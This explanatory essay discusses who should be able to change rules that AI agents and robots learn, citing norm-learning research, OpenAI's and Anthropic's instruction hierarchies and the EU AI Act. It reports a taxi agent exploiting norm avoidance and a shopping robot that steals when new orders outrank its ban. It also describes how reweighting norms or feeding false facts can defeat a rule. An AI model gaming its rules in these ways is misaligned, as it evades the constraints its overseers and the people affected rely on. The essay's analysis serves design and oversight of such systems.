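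If two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders determines which one prevails. If the norm's status is still unclear, the program treats it as not applying. The taxi learns to put avoiding violations ahead of earning reward.

An operator can also overrule the stakeholders by setting a norm to "on", which removes all its exceptions, or "off", which suspends it. Setting it to "none" leaves the decision to the stakeholders. Designers can protect sensitive norms by giving them no switch. Nobody can add a norm after training, because the taxi wouldn't have learned what that norm requires.

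Alcaraz tested the design with a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. In a second version, it got the best possible score of 140.5, partly by waiting until evening, when it could speed legally, an example of norm avoidance. In a third version, the program sometimes switched the speeding norm on when an exception would have applied, and the taxi learned to comply.

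That result is useful to an operator who wants the taxi to be more careful. But the experiments never switched a norm off, which is what someone who objects to a rule usually wants. They also had no human participants.

After training, the taxi no longer needs the stakeholders' models. Alcaraz suggests removing them to keep the stakeholders' information private, and reconnecting them if investigators need to examine an accident. With the models removed, a passenger who disputes a rule would have no arguments to answer. An operator could suspend the rule for her, but couldn't add an exception for her situation without retraining the taxi. Alcaraz suggests that a user might want this control, but doesn't settle which users should have it.

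### Should the user decide?

Two requests help test who should be allowed to change a rule. The shopping robot's owner wants it to drop its ban on stealing. Rosa's flatmate Ben taught their robot not to vacuum before nine on Saturdays, and Rosa wants to change that rule so that her floors are clean before her guests arrive.

The simplest view is that the user decides, because the agent is there to serve her. She knows her circumstances better than a distant designer does and has to live with the results. A robot that refuses her corrections may also keep repeating its mistakes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls an AI assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". It aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible.

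This view is wrong about stealing, because the owner may decide what her robot does with her own money, but the watch belongs to the shop. The view works better for house rules, at least when the user lives alone. Rosa doesn't live alone, and Ben is also a user. If each of them can change the other's rules, the robot will follow whoever spoke to it last.

### Should the community decide?

On a second view, one person can't repeal a social norm, because a norm depends on what many people do and expect. Kasenberg and colleagues describe moral and social norms as rules that people both obey and expect others to obey. Olson and Forbus, in *Learning Norms via NL Teachings*, cite a similar definition, in which enough people have to follow an instruction and demand that others follow it. One person's objection is therefore a single piece of evidence about what people expect.

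Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, describe a program that learns norms from evidence of this kind. It combines people's statements into a lower and an upper estimate of how well the evidence supports a norm, and adopts the norm if the midpoint is at least 0.9. Suppose each statement has a weight of 0.6, five people have said that something is wrong, and k people then say that it is permissible. Under Dempster's rule, the formula that the program uses, the estimates are:

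- Lower: (1 − 0.4⁵) × 0.4ᵏ / D
- Upper: 0.4ᵏ / D

where D = 1 − (1 − 0.4⁵)(1 − 0.4ᵏ). The midpoint is 0.98 after one objection, 0.94 after two and 0.87 after three. The program therefore keeps the norm until the third objection.

On this view, one disappointed shopper cannot overrule the ban on stealing. Rosa's request is harder to settle, because the community that matters is probably just her and Ben, and they disagree. Society may expect people to be quiet at night, but it has no norm for vacuuming in their hall at half past eight on a Saturday.

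Communities can also be wrong. If most of the robot's teachers approve of treating somebody badly, it will learn to do so, and their statements will outweigh the victim's objection. The formula also treats statements as independent, so one person with three accounts could have the same effect as three people.

### Should a designated authority decide?

Someone has to answer for what an agent does, and if anyone can change its rules, it may be impossible to tell who was responsible for a theft or an injury. A designated authority can keep a record, consider people who aren't present, and decide quickly when stakeholders disagree. Liao and colleagues note that manufacturers care about liability, which gives them a reason to want this role.

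A manufacturer or regulator would probably refuse to lift the ban on stealing, but it would be strange for Rosa to need a manufacturer's permission to vacuum her own hall. A parent or landlord might be a better authority over a home, but Rosa and Ben don't live with a parent, and few tenants would want their landlord to decide. Liao and colleagues also warn that if a single stakeholder defines moral behaviour for a system, the rules will benefit that stakeholder and give too little weight to the interests of others.

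It is often more useful to ask whom a rule protects than to look for one kind of person to decide about every rule. All three views do the latter, so none of them handles both requests well. The ban on stealing protects the shop, so the shopkeeper can waive it by giving the watch away, but the robot's owner can't. The quiet rule protects Ben, so he can withdraw it, while Rosa can argue that her guests matter more. If Ben disagrees, the two of them need to settle the ranking, and the robot shouldn't treat either one's instruction as final.

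This approach has limits. A speed limit protects strangers who can't all consent, so somebody has to act on their behalf. Other rules may protect the user from herself, such as a rule that stops a robot from serving her more alcohol. The argument for a designated authority is much stronger for rules like these.

### Moral rules that teaching can't remove

Kasenberg and colleagues suggested making some of the shopping robot's moral norms impossible to remove, and Olson and Forbus built and tested a version of this idea. Their program has five moral axioms. Four forbid harming an agent, treating people unfairly, limiting their freedom and limiting their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others. The program represents both the axioms and its learned norms as frames, as SocialBot does, rather than as temporal-logic formulas.

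Suppose people keep telling the program that kicking dogs is good. Its general knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms that agent. The program therefore concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible, and this conclusion overrides what people have told it. If no axiom applies, the program adopts what people have taught it.

Olson and Forbus took descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development and reversed every verdict. In this "Inverted World", teachers tell the program that people must hit each other, talk back to their teachers and eat with their fingers. A good learner should reject the moral reversals but accept the new conventions, since eating with your fingers is fine where everybody does it. The researchers compared the program with a version without axioms.

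| Test cases | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rules based on a prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral rules based on the duty to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The program rejected one convention because its general knowledge linked talking back to a teacher with harm. The six failures over helping occurred because a duty to help, unlike a ban on harm, doesn't extend to every way of acting on it. The program couldn't infer from its axiom that it should help an injured person, so it accepted the teachers' claim that it shouldn't. Olson and Forbus suggest more specific duties, such as donating once a year.

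These results are good evidence that axioms can block simple bad teaching without preventing a program from learning local customs. They are weaker evidence about disputed cases, because the researchers labelled rules to match their axioms where earlier studies disagreed about whether a rule was moral or conventional. The researchers also added missing moral concepts to the program's knowledge by hand.

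One question from the moral development studies would help with the two requests: would the act be okay if an authority said it was? Vacuuming at eight would be okay if Ben said it was, but most people would say that stealing still wouldn't be. A robot could use this question to decide which of its learned rules to protect, but somebody would still have to answer it for each rule.

People can also get around a protected rule if they can change the facts it depends on. A teacher who taught Olson and Forbus's program that dogs aren't agents could make kicking them acceptable without changing the axiom. If the shopping robot's owner could correct its facts, as the user of the wheelchair-mounted arm can, she could tell it that she had already bought the watch. The robot would then take the watch while obeying its ban on stealing. It should check such a claim with the shop, even if it usually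 accepts her word about what she has bought.

An axiom can also be wrong or too simple. Olson and Forbus mention a surgeon who has to cut a patient to cure them, a case where the program would conclude that harm is both forbidden and required. They consider such contradictions useful for identifying moral dilemmas, but resolving one requires a judgement about which duty matters more. They also treat their axioms as universal and explicitly reject some communities' moral beliefs. Someone who disputes an axiom would have to persuade the designers.

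### Rights to add, suspend, reweigh and delete

A robot can give a person the right to make some changes to its rules but not others. The table shows one reasonable way to divide these rights for the two requests.

| Right | Ban on stealing | Ben's quiet rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add another rule | Any user, as long as the ban outranks the new rule | Rosa or Ben |
| Suspend it | The shop, for its own goods | Ben |
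| Change its weight or rank | Nobody in the household | Rosa and Ben together |
| Delete it | Nobody in the household | Ben |

Suspending a rule is often the safest way to accept an objection, because the robot keeps the rule and its history. Ben could let Rosa vacuum early this Saturday and keep his quiet mornings for the rest of the year. The robot should give each suspension an end date, since a permanent suspension has the same effect as a deletion.

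The right to change weights needs particular care, because whoever holds it can disable a norm without deleting it. Suppose the owner of the simulated vacuum robot may not delete its norm against injuring humans but may change the norm's weight, and lowers it from 40,000 to 1. With the same one-in-eight chance of an injury at each step, leaving broken glass on the floor now carries an expected penalty of 1.125 per step (1 for the dirty floor plus 0.125 for the risk of injury). With the robot's discounting, that adds up to 112.5 if the glass stays there forever. This is less than the penalty of 200 for damaging itself, so the robot leaves the glass on the floor.

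Adding rules can have the same effect. The shopping robot stole after its owner had given it two harmless orders, because each new order outranked the ban on stealing. If the designers had fixed the ban at the top and placed all new rules below it, the later order would still have outranked the earlier one. The robot would have bought the glasses and left the watch, as its owner wanted.

A fixed top priority is more reliable than a trial run of each change, because a trial run after the owner's first order wouldn't have revealed the problem. Trial runs still help with rules that people may change, such as the one about vacuuming. The robot should also record who made each change and why, because manipulators can use any method of disputing rules to change them.

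### What users of deployed assistants may change

The companies behind the main AI assistants already divide up these rights. They write their rules in ordinary language instead of having the models infer temporal-logic rules from users' behaviour, but they face a similar question about whose instructions should take priority.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. At the top are hard rules that neither users nor developers can override. Developers' instructions come next, followed by users' instructions and then defaults that both groups can change. The model should refuse a user who asks for help making a bomb. It should generally comply with a user who asks it to "roast" her, because her request outranks the default policy against abuse. The main changes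 in the August 2026 update to the Model Spec, as listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits. Operators, the companies and individuals that build products with Claude, can adjust its behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows.

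| Who may change the rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Default policy against abuse, when a user asks for a roast | Defaults on crude language or harsh feedback |
| Developers or operators, but not users | Instructions that the developer sets for its product | Limits on Claude's tasks, or on the language it replies in |
| Neither | Hard safety rules, such as those on bomb-making | Hard constraints, such as those on weapons that could cause mass casualties |

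Anthropic's constitution also limits operators to protect users. An operator can restrict what Claude helps with, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. The constitution asks Claude to be more careful about instructions that unlock behaviour than about those that make it more cautious. This makes sense for many safety rules, but a rule that only makes a robot do less can still cause harm, as "never call an ambulance" would in a medical emergency.

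The roast fits the idea that people can waive rules that protect them. The user can accept insults aimed at herself, but this doesn't entitle her to have the model abuse someone else. Ranking users below developers doesn't by itself settle a dispute between two users, such as Rosa and Ben. Anthropic's constitution addresses this by letting operators give users different kinds of authority, so one user might direct a project's design and another its resources.

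In both cases, the company has final authority and can revise the document. The rankings describe what the companies want, and their models may not always follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. The shopping robot's planner, by contrast, computes its choice directly from the priorities, so an argument can't change how it applies a top-ranked rule unless somebody changes the list or the facts.

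### A legal power to override the output

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and watch for their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to stop the system, decide not to use it, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

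Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override its output, but not that they be able to change the rule behind it. Suppose a screening program has learned to reject applicants who took a year off work. A recruiter who oversees it can reverse the rejection of a woman who spent that year caring for her father, but the program still has the rule and may reject the next carer. If the recruiter's company changes the rule, that could count as a substantial modification, and the company would then take on the legal obligations of a provider under Article 25.

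Unlike the recruiter, the applicant can't override the system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that are based on high-risk systems and significantly affect them. For some fully automated decisions, the GDPR also lets people contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Both rights concern the decision about that person, so she could win her case without changing the rule for anyone else. A company could therefore meet these requirements without fixing a rule, even if its recruiters had to keep reversing the same mistake.
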